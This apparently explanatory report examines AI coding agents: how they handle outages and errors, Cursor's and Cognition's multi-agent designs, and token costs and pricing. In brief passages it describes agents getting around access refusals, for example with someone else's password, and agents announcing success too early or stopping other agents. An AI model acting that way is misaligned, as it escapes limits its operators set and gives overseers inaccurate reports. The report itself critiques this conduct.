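A GitHub outage stops any agent, whatever its vendor, that needs GitHub to fetch code, run CI or open PRs. On 6 August, GitHub Actions, which runs CI for many projects, had an incident that lasted almost 11 hours. An agent that keeps working until CI passes might mistake a CI failure caused by an outage for a bug in its code and start changing code that was correct.

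The GitHub outage of 17 August lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* attributes the outage to a component that had not scaled with traffic, after monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. Retries then made the outage longer. According to the newsletter Main Branch, a bug in the VS Code editor turned each failed request for a Copilot access token into many more, and traffic rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. Copilot's token service recovered almost four and a half hours after most of GitHub.

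On 20 August, by contrast, Copilot's cloud agents finished their work normally, but their status and results appeared late because of a database problem. A developer who assumed that a run had stalled and restarted it would have paid for the same work twice.

### Retrying, trying another way or asking a person

Woo and colleagues sort errors by what the agent should do next. After a temporary error, such as an overloaded server, the agent should repeat the call if doing so is safe. If the error identifies a wrong value, the agent should correct it. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. Other errors, such as a missing file, can call for any of these responses.

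Models don't reliably make even the simple choice to retry after a temporary error. In one of Woo's experiments, five of the six open-weight models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. On a benchmark, a separate message stating the kind of error and what to do raised success on visible errors by 10.5 to 14.2 percentage points. The advice helped more when it was based on the exact fault rather than a guess from the error text. These models were much weaker than those in the leading products, but a harness that already classifies its errors, like Cursor's, could pass the error class to the model with little extra work.

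For temporary errors, the harness can often retry without involving the model, which saves tokens. It should wait longer after each attempt, vary the wait so that thousands of agents don't retry at once, and stop after a few attempts. Retries at several levels multiply, so if the model, the harness and the network software each try three times, one action can produce 27 requests. After the August outages, GitHub began applying consistent limits and budgets to retries between its services.

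When retrying a call can't work, the agent needs another way to reach the goal. If web search is down, for example, it may be able to find the documentation in the codebase. But the agent shouldn't always work around an error. Kaynar and colleagues gave every task an alternative route, and when the system refused access to a file, they counted finding such a route as a success. Woo and colleagues instead counted stopping as the right response to a refusal. In a company, a refusal may be a deliberate limit, and an agent that gets around it with someone else's password causes a second problem.

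A person should therefore decide whether to grant more access. The agent should also ask when it can't tell whether an irreversible action has happened. For example, if a timeout interrupts a batch of payment reminders, and the mail service offers neither idempotency keys nor a list of sent messages, retrying may send thousands of customers the same reminder twice. While it waits for an answer, the agent can leave the batch alone, finish the parts of the task that don't depend on it, and report which customers may not have received a reminder.

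## Do several agents work better than one?

Several coding agents can get more done than one if the work divides into nearly independent pieces, or if one agent writes the code and the others only review or advise. When several agents write closely connected code at the same time, they tend to make incompatible decisions. Cursor and Cognition have both built multi-agent systems and described what went wrong, but have published little that compares these systems with a single agent on the same work.

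### Cognition's case against it

In June 2025 Walden Yan of Cognition published *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, an essay about subagents. A subagent is an agent that another agent launches to do part of its task in a separate context.

Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The main agent assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, describes how the first subagent misunderstands its task and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., while the second builds a bird that doesn't move like the one in Flappy Bird. The main agent then has to combine the two mismatched pieces.

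Floyd notes in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that giving each subagent the full original task also fails, though less obviously. Both subagents know which game they are copying, but they still can't see each other's work, so they may draw the bird and the background in different styles.

Yan concluded that agents should share the full record of earlier work, not just messages about it. A second principle, quoted in LangChain's *How and when to build multi agent systems*, was that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results".

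Suppose the invoice company has one agent calculate late fees and another build the monthly statement. The first agent rounds each fee to the nearest cent, while the second adds up the exact fees and rounds only the total. A customer with three late fees of €10.004 is charged €10.00 on each invoice, or €30.00 in total, but the statement shows €30.01. Each agent's code passes its own tests, and neither agent violated its instructions, which didn't say how to round.

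Reading is easier to divide than writing, as LangChain points out. Two agents searching different parts of a codebase may return overlapping notes, which wastes a little of the main agent's time, but if they edit the code on different assumptions, someone has to reconcile it. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a similar account of its research agents the day after Yan's essay, and also found that read-only agents were the first good use for multi-agent systems.

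Yan preferred a single agent with carefully managed context. He compared splitting up a task to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on (jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025)). His essay offered an argument and an invented example but no measurements. He limited his verdict to the agents of 2025, writing that collaborating agents that year produced only "fragile systems" (quoted by Floyd).

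### Cursor's five designs

Lin's attempt to build a web browser with a single agent failed because the task was too big. He then had the agent work out which parts of the browser depended on which, and started agents by hand on parts that could proceed at the same time. Lin reports that this produced more code but not much better results. The agents couldn't communicate, and none of them could give feedback on the project as a whole.

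Cursor then let the agents organize themselves. All had the same role, and a shared file listed what each was doing. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to lock the file before changing it, which made the others wait. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents kept the lock too long or failed to release it, some crashed while holding it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as one to three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. More detailed prompts didn't help.

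The second version used optimistic concurrency control instead of locks. Any agent could read the file at any time, but a change failed if another agent had altered the file since the first one last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents avoided anything that might conflict with the others' work. They made small, safe changes and left the hard parts of the browser alone, so they could work for a long time without making progress.

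In the third design, Cursor gave the agents different jobs. A planner set out the approach and the expected results. An executor took charge of carrying out the plan and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end whether another round was necessary. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round lasted until its slowest worker finished. If each of 20 workers has a 5% chance of getting stuck for two hours on a ten-minute task, at least one will get stuck in 64% of rounds, leaving the others with nothing to do. Because the plan was fixed for each round, an agent that had gone in a bad direction also couldn't change course until the next one.

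Cursor therefore removed the separate planner and the judge, and let the executor plan continuously without waiting for every worker. The executor now had nine jobs, including exploring the code, starting tasks, reviewing and merging the results, and deciding when the work was done. Besides announcing success too early, it went to sleep at random, stopped agents that were running, and wrote code itself when it should have delegated. It also would not plan more than a few narrow tasks at a time.

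The fifth design separated planning from coding completely. A root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It starts a subplanner for any part of the project that is large enough, and subplanners can start their own. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the codebase, without talking to other workers. It then sends the planner that requested the task a single written handoff covering what it did, where it departed from the task, and any concerns. The planner can then create new tasks immediately, even if it had judged its part finished.

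The extra layers of planners keep any one agent from having to read everything. If 300 workers each send a 500-token handoff to a single planner, it has to read 150,000 tokens. If the handoffs are split evenly among ten subplanners, each reads 15,000 tokens and can pass a much shorter report to the root planner. Every shorter report leaves something out, which leads to the disadvantage Yan described.

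Cursor had also added an integrator, an agent that checked quality and combined the workers' changes. With hundreds of workers and one integrator, finished work piled up, so Cursor removed the integrator and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves.

### Letting some commits be wrong

The final system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour and made 10 million tool calls in a week. Lin writes that nobody had to intervene once it had started. But the commit count measures activity rather than progress, because a commit that repairs another agent's mistake counts as much as one that adds a feature.

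Cursor reached this speed only after it stopped requiring every commit to be fully correct. Under the strict rule, one typo or one changed function could halt the whole system. Workers abandoned their own tasks to fix the problem, and many tried at once, overwriting each other's repairs.

Some invented numbers illustrate why strictness wastes so much time at this scale. If 1% of 1,000 commits an hour break something, there are ten breaks an hour. If each takes ten minutes to repair, and breaks occur at random, the codebase is free of them only about 19% of the time. A system that stopped whenever anything was broken would be idle for most of the day. The same rule would hardly slow a single agent that makes five commits an hour.

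Cursor let worker agents keep working despite an error in the code and rely on another agent to fix it soon. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady, but doesn't give a number. He thinks such a system also needs a separate clean branch, where an agent regularly copies the code and fixes it before release.

This works for errors that other agents notice, such as code that no longer compiles. The invoice agent, however, wrongly assumed that amounts exclude tax. An error like that doesn't break anything, so no other agent has a reason to fix it. With hundreds of workers, it may also spread further before anyone finds it, because more code will depend on it.

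### The browser

The agents worked on the browser for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. Cursor announced the result in January 2026 and put the source code on GitHub. Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that skeptics soon noticed the project's CI was failing and it had no instructions for building the browser.

Cursor added instructions within days. Willison followed them on a Mac and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, but its buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. Willison's blog was readable, but a quotation mark that should have appeared once was repeated. Willison had recently predicted that this would take until 2029 and found the result very impressive, but didn't expect such browsers to compete with Chrome or Firefox any time soon.

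Willison's test shows that the browser worked after Cursor had responded to the criticism, but not whether the version Cursor first announced could be compiled. A failing CI is a bad sign but doesn't prove that it couldn't, since a single broken test can also make CI fail. Lin's policy of tolerating errors makes a failing CI unsurprising, and a cleanup before the announcement might have prevented it.

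In the later of his two accounts, Lin writes that the browser "was not intended to be used externally" and that Cursor expected imperfections. That is a reasonable answer to complaints about a misplaced plus sign, but a weaker one to complaints about missing build instructions, because Cursor had invited people to explore the code.

Cursor had also described the task as building a browser from scratch, which was at least partly wrong for that version. Willison took the obvious display errors as evidence that the agents hadn't simply put a new window around an existing browser engine, but a program can draw its own pages and still use existing libraries for other difficult work. Lin acknowledges that the agents used libraries for some things they could have written themselves, and blames the instructions. He doesn't say how much of the browser depended on those libraries. In a later run, Cursor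 listed the libraries that agents must not use, and Lin says this corrected the problem.

Other gaps in the instructions also had large effects. Agents told to implement the web's technical specifications spent their time on features that hardly any page uses. They neglected the browser's speed until Cursor demanded it and enforced time limits. The browser's first version also had an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser. A developer watching one agent might catch such a misunderstanding in ten minutes, but hundreds of agents can write a great deal of code in that time.

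A browser is also an unusually good project for many agents to work on together. Public specifications describe in detail how it should behave, and the codebase included copies of several. Willison considers the existing test suites for web standards a "cheat code" for this kind of work. Few companies have comparable specifications or tests for their own software.

Cursor's other experiments were closer to ordinary work. In one, agents moved Cursor's own codebase from Solid to React, two systems for building user interfaces. The migration took more than three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed CI and early checks but still needed careful review when Lin described it. Someone who reads 500 lines an hour would need more than 13 working weeks just to read the additions.

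In another experiment, an agent rewrote the video rendering in a forthcoming product and made it 25 times faster, and Cursor merged the code. Lin credits the work to "a long-running agent", so the clearest practical success in his account seems to have come from one agent with a well-defined task.

### Cognition's revision: one writer and a reviewer

On 22 April 2026, Yan published a second essay, *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. Cognition's customers had begun to run several agents at once anyway, and then had trouble managing them and reviewing the results. Yan still advised against having agents write in parallel. But Cognition (2026) said a narrower kind of system now worked, in which additional agents "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent at a time changes the code.

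The best example is Devin Review, a separate agent that checks pull requests. ZenML reports that it finds an average of two bugs in each pull request Devin writes, and that about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors, missed edge cases and security flaws. After Devin fixes them and resubmits the code, the reviewer often finds new bugs.

Cognition deliberately starts the reviewer without Devin's context, although this seems to contradict Yan's first principle. After hours of work, Devin's context is full of old commands and abandoned ideas, and context rot may have affected its judgment. The reviewer reads only the change and whatever other code it needs. Since it hasn't seen the instructions, it can also question something the user mistakenly asked for, such as an insecure way of storing passwords. If it disagrees with Devin, it leaves a comment instead of writing a second, incompatible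 version of the code.

In the late-fee run, a reviewer like this would not have seen the summary that wrongly said invoice amounts exclude tax. If it had looked up how the software now creates invoices, it could have found the mistake. But it wouldn't have known the company's rule against changing invoices already sent. Devin is supposed to supply that kind of knowledge when it decides which of the reviewer's comments to act on, but an agent that had lost the rule during compaction couldn't.

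Cognition's figures don't include how many of the reported bugs were false alarms or how many real bugs the reviewer missed. If all the findings are correct, Devin's PRs contain more than one severe bug each, on average, before review, which would be a strong reason to use a reviewer but would also reflect poorly on Devin, which Cognition also sells. The figures also don't show whether a second agent is necessary, because ZenML reports no comparison with Devin checking its own work in the same number of rounds.

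By May 2026 the reviewer was checking hundreds of thousands of PRs a day, according to Cognition's *Fast and Comprehensive Code Review, Now in Windsurf* (2026).

### A cheap model that asks a stronger one

Cognition also tried having a small, fast model write the code and send questions to a larger one when it got stuck. Cognition called the larger model a "smart friend". In the first version, from October 2025, Cognition's SWE-1.5 wrote the code and could query Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition saw some improvement but concluded that SWE-1.5 wasn't good enough for the job.

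The weaker model has to recognize when a problem is beyond it, and often it can't. For example, an agent that doesn't suspect a problem with December invoices won't ask for help with them. Cognition tried requiring at least one consultation per task and setting fixed rules, such as always asking for help when two sets of changes conflict.

The small model's questions were also too narrow. Sending the adviser a copy of the whole context with a broad question, such as what to do next, worked better than asking about one detail. The adviser needed guidance too, because it tended to guess what was in important files the small model hadn't opened instead of telling the small model to read them and ask again. A later model, SWE-1.6, made better use of the help but still fell short of what Cognition wanted. Cognition now thinks that prompts alone won't fix this and plans to train its models to consult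 each other.

Pairing two strong models worked better. Cognition ran Claude and GPT models together in its product and saw gains on difficult tasks, though ZenML gives no figures. Here the agent asks for help because the other model is better at a particular job, such as debugging or writing tests, and it doesn't need to judge its own limits as precisely.

Cognition has since also offered the opposite arrangement. Its *Devin Docs* describes Fusion, in which a leading model delegates work to a cheaper "sidekick". The stronger model decides what to delegate, which avoids the main weakness of the smart friend.

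### Managers and Bots

A month before Yan's second essay, Cognition gave Devin the ability to manage other Devins. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a coordinator that divides a task, gives each piece to an agent on its own machine, and combines the results. The coordinator can correct an agent while it works, or stop one that has gone off track. It can also read an agent's full record afterwards to find where it got stuck, which is close to what Yan recommended in 2025.

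Cognition's reason for this design is that a single agent's focus declines as its context fills up. It suggests using the design for work that divides easily into separate tasks, such as testing every page of a website, checking many packages for security flaws, or replacing one set of icons with another throughout a codebase. An agent testing the login page hardly needs to know what another has found on the settings page.

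Cognition applies the rule of one writer to each piece of a project, so several managed Devins write code at the same time. The coordinator is supposed to divide the work so that the pieces don't depend on the same decisions, which is harder for a new product feature than for icons. Cognition says that getting one agent's discoveries to the others is an open problem. For example, if the agent working on late fees finds out that invoice amounts include tax, the agent working on statements needs to know before it finishes.

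For work that follows a known pattern, Cognition also lets users replace the managing agent with an ordinary Python script. The script starts many Devin sessions, passes results from one stage to the next, and can resume where it stopped. This avoids the risk that a managing agent will skip a step or report success too early, but the script can't change the plan when something unexpected happens.

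Devin Bots extend the manager's job from one task to a continuing goal. Each Bot has its own memory and permissions. According to Cognition's *Release notes*, a Bot breaks the work down, runs Devin sessions in parallel on separate machines, and keeps each one going until its PR is ready to merge. A Bot that maintains the Android version of an iPhone app, for example, assigns new work whenever the iPhone version changes. It chooses different models for planning, design and routine code, as Shao reports, and contacts people when it is blocked or needs a decision.

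In April Cognition called swarms, in which agents negotiate freely with each other, "mostly a distraction". Its customers can now allow Bots in the same group to message each other. These Bots differ from the swarms Cognition rejected because they still have separate goals and manage their own agents, but two Bots that look after the same code could cause some of the same confusion.

Shao reports that use of Bots by several dozen early customers grew tenfold in two weeks. In December Cognition called Bots its fastest-growing product and wrote that they were turning "every bug report into a shipped fix". It did not name the customer or say how many bug reports there were. Growth in the first weeks after a launch mostly reflects curiosity. Bots have been on sale for less than three weeks, so nobody yet knows how well a Bot maintains an app over a year.

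### Comparing a team with one agent

A fair comparison would give one agent and a team of agents the same model, tasks and number of tokens, and repeat each run many times. If the team uses more tokens, it may do better only because of the extra computing power. A single agent could use the same number of tokens to run longer, check its work again, or make several separate attempts from which a person or a test picks the best.

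Cursor's account doesn't include such a test. Lin wanted to know whether ten times the computing power could produce ten times as much useful work. He reports that the number of tokens the system processes grows in proportion to the number of agents "in a useful manner". But token counts only measure how much the agents read and write, and Lin doesn't compare finished features. Anthropic's harness with a planner and an evaluator did build a better program than a single agent, but it cost more than 20 times as much, so the improvement may have come from the extra spending rather than the teamwork.

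Anthropic now advises customers to start with one agent. Its *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams of developers that created separate agents for planning, writing and reviewing, and found that each handoff lost context and that the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic names three situations in which several agents do well, and says that elsewhere the overhead of coordination usually outweighs the benefit. This advice comes from experience rather than a controlled study, but Anthropic earns money from tokens, so it has little reason to discourage customers from using more of them.

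Cursor and Cognition both found that agents with equal roles organize themselves badly, and both now use a hierarchy. Planners divide the work, and each worker starts with a narrow task on its own copy of the code. The companies' products are also converging. In a passage that Latent Space quotes, Cursor describes its purpose as helping developers build a "factory" of agent fleets.

Cursor and Cognition still disagree about conflicting changes and about review. Cursor's research system lets hundreds of agents push to the same branch and accepts some conflicts because other agents can fix them later. Cognition tries to prevent conflicting decisions. Cursor removed both its judge and its integrator, while Cognition considers a separate reviewer one of its most successful uses of a second agent.

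Much of this difference probably comes from what each company was building. Cursor could leave an experimental browser broken for days, and in one run the agents took a few days to get a badly broken codebase working again. Cognition's customers include banks, whose engineers have to approve each change and answer for it. For the invoice company, Cursor's approach might suit a prototype that nobody uses yet, but the code that charges customers needs one writer and a careful reviewer.

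## How do cost and waiting time decide whether an agent is worth using?

For a small change, human review usually costs more than the agent's tokens, so the share of changes people accept matters more than the price of the model. In long runs, tokens can become the main expense because their cost grows faster than the number of steps. Waiting time matters most when a developer is watching the agent.

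### Why long runs are expensive

The harness has to send the model the whole text again at every step. Suppose a run starts with *c* tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each step adds *g* tokens of output and tool results. The model reads *c* tokens at the first step, *c* + *g* at the next, then *c* + 2*g*, and so on. Over *n* steps, the input adds up to

*nc* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

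With *c* = 20,000, *g* = 2,000 and *n* = 100, the formula gives 11.9 million tokens, although the text is only 218,000 tokens long at the last step. A run of 200 steps would use 43.8 million, almost four times as many, because of the *n*² in the formula. Compaction slows this growth. If the harness replaced the first 100 steps with a 5,000-token summary, the 200 steps would use about 24.3 million.

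Model providers lower the bill with prompt caching. The provider stores its intermediate calculations for text it has already processed and reuses them if the next request begins with exactly the same tokens. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this repeated text costs roughly a tenth of the normal price. In the 100-step example, only 218,000 of the 11.9 million tokens are new, so caching cuts the input cost by 88%, to the full price of about 1.4 million tokens.

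Measured savings are smaller, partly because the discount doesn't apply to the model's output. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on long agent tasks and found that caching cut the total cost by 41% to 80%. The caching method that saved the most money wasn't always the one that saved the most time.

### What breaks the cache

When one character in a prompt changes, the provider processes everything after it again at full price. Zhang and colleagues studied 120 caching faults that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In 108 cases, the agent gave no error message and worked as before, but cost more or ran more slowly. PrivateGPT put the exact time at the start of its instructions, so no two requests began alike. Its developer fixed this by giving only the date. Another agent rebuilt its instructions on every turn, which raised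 its cost by about 75%.

The most common cause, with 37 cases, was a hard-coded check of the model's name. The agent used caching only for names it recognized, so it missed the discount when a model was new or renamed. The study covers only faults that somebody noticed and fixed, so it can't show how common they are. But when the researchers searched 571 other agent projects, they found 32 more faults, including one in Anthropic's software development kit.

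Shortening the context also breaks the cache. One agent deleted old images from the conversation after three turns, so the provider had to process the rest of the conversation again. A harness that keeps removing old tool results to save tokens may therefore cost more to run than one that does a single large compaction.

Cached text also expires. When Anthropic cut its default cache lifetime from an hour to five minutes, products that hadn't changed got the discount less often. If the agent in the example waits ten minutes for a build near the end of its run, the input for its next turn costs about nine times as much as usual.

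Each model has its own cache, so switching models during a run makes the next turn slower and more expensive. Heule and Katz report that Cursor has tried summarizing the conversation at the switch, which reduces the extra cost but can lose details. Databricks, a data company that sells tools for controlling AI spending, warns that with popular models even changing the amount of reasoning starts a new cache. It recommends choosing a model at the start of a session and keeping it.

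### What runs cost in practice

Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) breaks down the cost of a typical FrontierCode task.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 3 million tokens, $0.77 | 4.5 million tokens, $2.31 |
| Uncached input | 70,000 tokens, $0.84 | 85,000 tokens, $0.54 |
| Output | 21,000 tokens, $1.07 | 26,000 tokens, $0.66 |
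| Total | $2.68 | $3.51 |

Fable 5.1 costs twice as much per output token as Opus 5 but less per task, mainly because its cached text costs 75% less than the standard rate. At the standard rate, the same task would have cost $4.99. Fable 5.1 also used a third fewer tokens, but that alone wouldn't have made it cheaper than Opus 5. Databricks also found, in tests on its own codebase, that a model's token price is a poor guide to what a task costs, and that the harness makes a large difference.

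Which tokens cost the most depends on the model's prices and the length of the run. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that cached input was the largest part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's bill at every stage of the work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found that output made up 2.7% of Kimi K3's tokens but 51% of its cost. Output grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while cached input grows roughly with the square of that number, so cached input should take a larger share of the bill in longer runs.

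The cost of a single run is hard to predict. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 SWE-bench tasks. When the same model repeated a task, its most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The most expensive runs were no more accurate than moderately expensive ones, and the agent often opened and edited the same files repeatedly during them.

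Failures also tend to cost more than successes. All eight models used more tokens on the tasks that none of them could solve than on those that all of them could. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi K2. The models were also poor at predicting how many tokens they would need, and nearly always guessed too low. Most of these models are now out of date.

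Clearer instructions can lower the cost. Smékal ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five SWE-bench tasks, varying the detail in the instructions. Cutting a full specification down to a short description of what the user wants raised the cost by 29.7% on average, and by 115% on one task. The cut had no clear effect on the success rate, but four of the five tasks were so easy that the model almost always solved them. Pasting in the failing test's error output was often the cheapest option when the model was set to low reasoning effort.

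Smékal also tried to predict the cost of a new task from the other four, and was typically wrong by 161%. One trial run, which cost 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%. A team that plans to run an agent on hundreds of similar files could try it on a few first, then budget about twice the predicted cost. In Smékal's data, 1.9 times the prediction was enough in 90% of cases.

### The cost of an accepted change

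The price of a run leaves out the reviewer's time and the runs that come to nothing. A more useful figure is

cost per accepted change = (run cost + review cost) / acceptance rate.

Suppose a run costs the invoice company $5 and a review takes $30 of an engineer's time. If engineers accept 60% of the changes, each accepted change costs $58. Raising the acceptance rate to 80% lowers that to $44, while halving the cost of the run lowers it only to $54. The formula assumes that a rejected change is worth nothing and takes as long to review as an accepted one.

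If an engineer costs $90 an hour, $58 pays for about 39 minutes of work, so the agent saves money only on tasks that would take an engineer longer. The true threshold is higher because someone also has to write the instructions and deal with any bugs the reviewer misses.

The choice between a cheaper run and a better one depends on whether the run costs more than the review. Raising acceptance from 60% to 80% cuts the cost per accepted change by a quarter, whatever the run and review cost. Halving the run cost saves more only if the run costs more than the review. Anthropic's four-hour run on the music program cost $124, so with a $30 review, halving the run cost would save more than the higher acceptance rate. Tokens also make up most of the cost when review is nearly free, as in a migration where a script compares the old and new outputs.

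Cognition argues that vendors should quote the cost per completed task instead of the price per token, which is an improvement. But the $2.68 in its comparison seems to be the average cost across all attempted tasks, including failures, and it covers only tokens.

### From flat subscriptions to usage charges

Cursor's subscription used to include 500 requests a month. Customers who used them up could pay for more or wait in a slower queue, according to Cursor's *Plans & Usage*. This pricing made sense when every request cost about the same. But an agent might make three tool calls or three hundred for one request, and Cursor had to pay the model provider for all of them.

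On 16 June 2025, Cursor changed its $20 Pro plan to limit computing instead of requests. Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes* says subscribers got at least $20 of model use a month at API prices, the rates model companies charge developers. Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, quotes the company's explanation that the hardest requests had come to cost ten times more.

Many subscribers hadn't understood the change and ran up charges they didn't expect. In *Pricing Megathread and Q&A* (2025), a thread on Cursor's forum, one customer describes getting a warning four days after renewing that, at the current rate, the month's allowance would run out more than three weeks early. The customer also complained that poor answers were using up the tokens, and others in the thread said they had canceled. Cursor (2025) apologized for communicating the change badly and refunded unexpected charges from the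 first three weeks, but it kept the new system.

Cognition first sold Devin at a flat price of $500 a month. In April 2025, it cut the entry price to $20 and began charging for extra use, as VentureBeat reported. It billed by the agent's working time, so customers paid more when the agent was slow. The rate was $2.25 for about 15 minutes, or about $9 an hour, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Both companies now combine a subscription with usage charges. Cursor has been part of The X Subscription since 12 October 2026, along with the chatbot Grok and the social network X, but existing customers can keep their old plans (SpaceXSI, *Introducing The X Subscription*, 2026). The table draws on Cursor's *Models & Pricing* and Cognition's *Plans and Pricing*.

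| | Cursor | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Individual plans, per month | $8, $30, $100 or $200 | $20 or $200 |
| Cheapest plan with cloud agents | $30 | $20 |
| Teams, per month | $30, $100 or $200 per seat | $80 plus $40 per full seat |
| Included use | Weekly allowance, Cursor's own models only | Daily and weekly allowance, including other companies' models |
| Other companies' models | API price from the first request | API price after the allowance runs out |

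A Cursor customer who uses Claude pays for every token on top of the subscription. The company's own models, such as Grok 4.7 and Composer 2.5, cost nothing extra until the weekly allowance runs out, which gives customers a reason to choose them even when another model would do better work.

Teams also pay Cursor a fee of $0.25 per million tokens, including cached tokens, on most outside models. The fee would add about 77 cents to a $2.68 bill for a task with the token counts that Cognition measured for Fable 5.1. Models with very low prices for cached tokens are exempt.

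### Overspending and budgets in 2026

Under usage pricing, the customer pays more when a run is long or wasteful. Uber used up its AI budget early in 2026 and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that Meta and AT&T also set limits, and that Amazon dropped a leaderboard that ranked employees by how much AI they used. Some companies had accidentally spent tens of millions of dollars on AI in one month (Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls*, 2026).

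*CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports more extreme cases, including one employee who used more than $150,000 of tokens in a month. According to data from the payments company Ramp, the companies that rely most on AI spent about $7,500 per employee each month. That figure covers all uses of AI, and few companies spend close to that much.

Uber's limit of $1,500 a month is less strict than it sounds. At $5 a run, it pays for 300 runs, which would take 100 hours to review at 20 minutes each. The limit mostly affects people who start very long runs, or more runs than they can review.

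The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes the founder of a company with about 700 people, where one person spent around $10,000 on tokens in a week because of a caching mistake, then fixed it. The founder considers $2,000 a month per employee acceptable because engineers there earn $200,000 to $400,000 a year. But comparing token spending with salaries shows only that the company can afford the tokens. To justify $24,000 a year, the agent has to save an engineer earning $300,000 about 8% of their time, after subtracting the time spent on instructions and review.

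Databricks gives its own engineers separate daily and monthly budgets, which they can raise without waiting for approval (Agrawal, Cao and colleagues, in *How Databricks manages its own coding agent spend*). A daily budget can stop an agent stuck in a loop overnight before it spends the whole month's money. Shao reports that customers can give each Devin Bot its own budget. A limit on each run would make sense too, since Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive runs were no more likely to succeed.

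Another issue of The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* summarizes Databricks' interviews with engineers at Stripe, Coinbase, Uber and Ramp. Switching to open models saved the most money, followed by automatically choosing a suitable model for each task. Spending limits and shorter contexts helped much less. In August 2026, AI spending fell by 10% among the top 1% of businesses in Ramp's data. These businesses may have been using AI less or paying less for the same work.

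### Cognition's guarantee

In June 2026, Cognition offered its large customers a guarantee of up to $10 million in credits if Devin delivers less engineering value than the customer pays for (Wu, 2026, *AI should earn its keep*). Near the end of the yearly contract, Cognition adds up the hours of engineering work that its estimator attributes to Devin, converts them to money at a standard global rate, and compares the total with the customer's spending.

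The guarantee gives Cognition a reason to care whether Devin's work is useful, because runs that end in unmerged PRs don't count toward it. But Cognition runs the estimator and sets the hourly rate. It also compensates customers with more Devin usage rather than money, which customers disappointed with Devin may not want.

The guarantee also doesn't count the customer's own time. Suppose a bank spends $1 million on Devin, and Cognition credits Devin with 20,000 hours at $50 each. That equals the bank's spending, so Cognition owes nothing. But if the bank's engineers spent 6,000 hours writing instructions and reviewing the results, the bank has lost $300,000 at the same rate. If Devin returns 6 to 15 times what customers spend, as Wu has said elsewhere, the guarantee will almost never cost Cognition anything.

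### Mixing expensive and cheap models

Cognition has published several figures for the savings from Devin Fusion, in which a cheaper model does most of the work. Its June 2026 launch announcement advertised 60% lower cost, while ZenML's summary of the system, *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* (2026), gives 35%. In August, Cognition reported that Fusion cost $1.43 per FrontierCode task, 47% less than Fable 5.1 alone, with almost the same score (63.2 and 63.6). The figures probably differ because Cognition compared Fusion with different models and settings.

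If each change needs a $30 review and 60% are accepted, the 47% saving only lowers the cost per accepted change from about $54.50 to $52.40. If the cheaper model's mistakes lowered acceptance to 57%, Fusion would cost more per accepted change than Fable 5.1 alone. A company that runs thousands of migration tasks with automatic checks could save a great deal with the same percentage.

Fusion can also switch models mid-session, which Databricks advises against because of the cache. Delegating a subtask should do less harm if the expensive model keeps its own conversation and the cheap one works in a separate context. Cognition's cost per task already includes any cache misses on the benchmark, but switching could cost more in longer sessions.

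### Where the waiting time goes

Part of the wait is for the model to read its context and write its answer. The rest is for tools, builds and CI to run, and for people to answer questions or review the result. This invented example compares a short run that a developer watches with a cloud run on the invoice software. In both runs, the model writes 21,000 tokens, as in Cognition's typical task, at 70 tokens a second.

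| | Watched run | Cloud run |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Tools and builds | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| CI | Not needed yet | 15 minutes |
| Waiting for a person | None | 3 hours |
| Total | 7 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |

Cognition says its SWE-1.6 model can write up to 950 tokens a second. At that speed, the model would finish writing in 22 seconds instead of five minutes. The watched run would take a third as long, but the cloud run would be only 2% shorter. Shortening CI or getting a reviewer to look sooner would speed up the cloud run more.

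If a developer who costs $90 an hour does nothing but wait during the seven-minute run, the wait costs $10.50, twice as much as the run. The fast model would cut the cost of waiting by about $7. But if it were also weaker, and the acceptance rate fell from 60% to 50%, the extra failures would cost about as much as the shorter wait saved. Claude Code's users faced a similar choice in the spring of 2026 and preferred better answers to faster ones.

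Many developers start something else instead of watching a screen for seven minutes, as some participants in METR's second trial did. Neither Cursor nor Cognition has published figures on how often developers abandon a slow run or how much time they lose by switching between tasks.

In Amplifying's samples of public projects, PRs with a human review typically took about two hours or longer to merge, many times longer than the model takes to write the code for a typical task.

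### Unanswered questions and parallel runs

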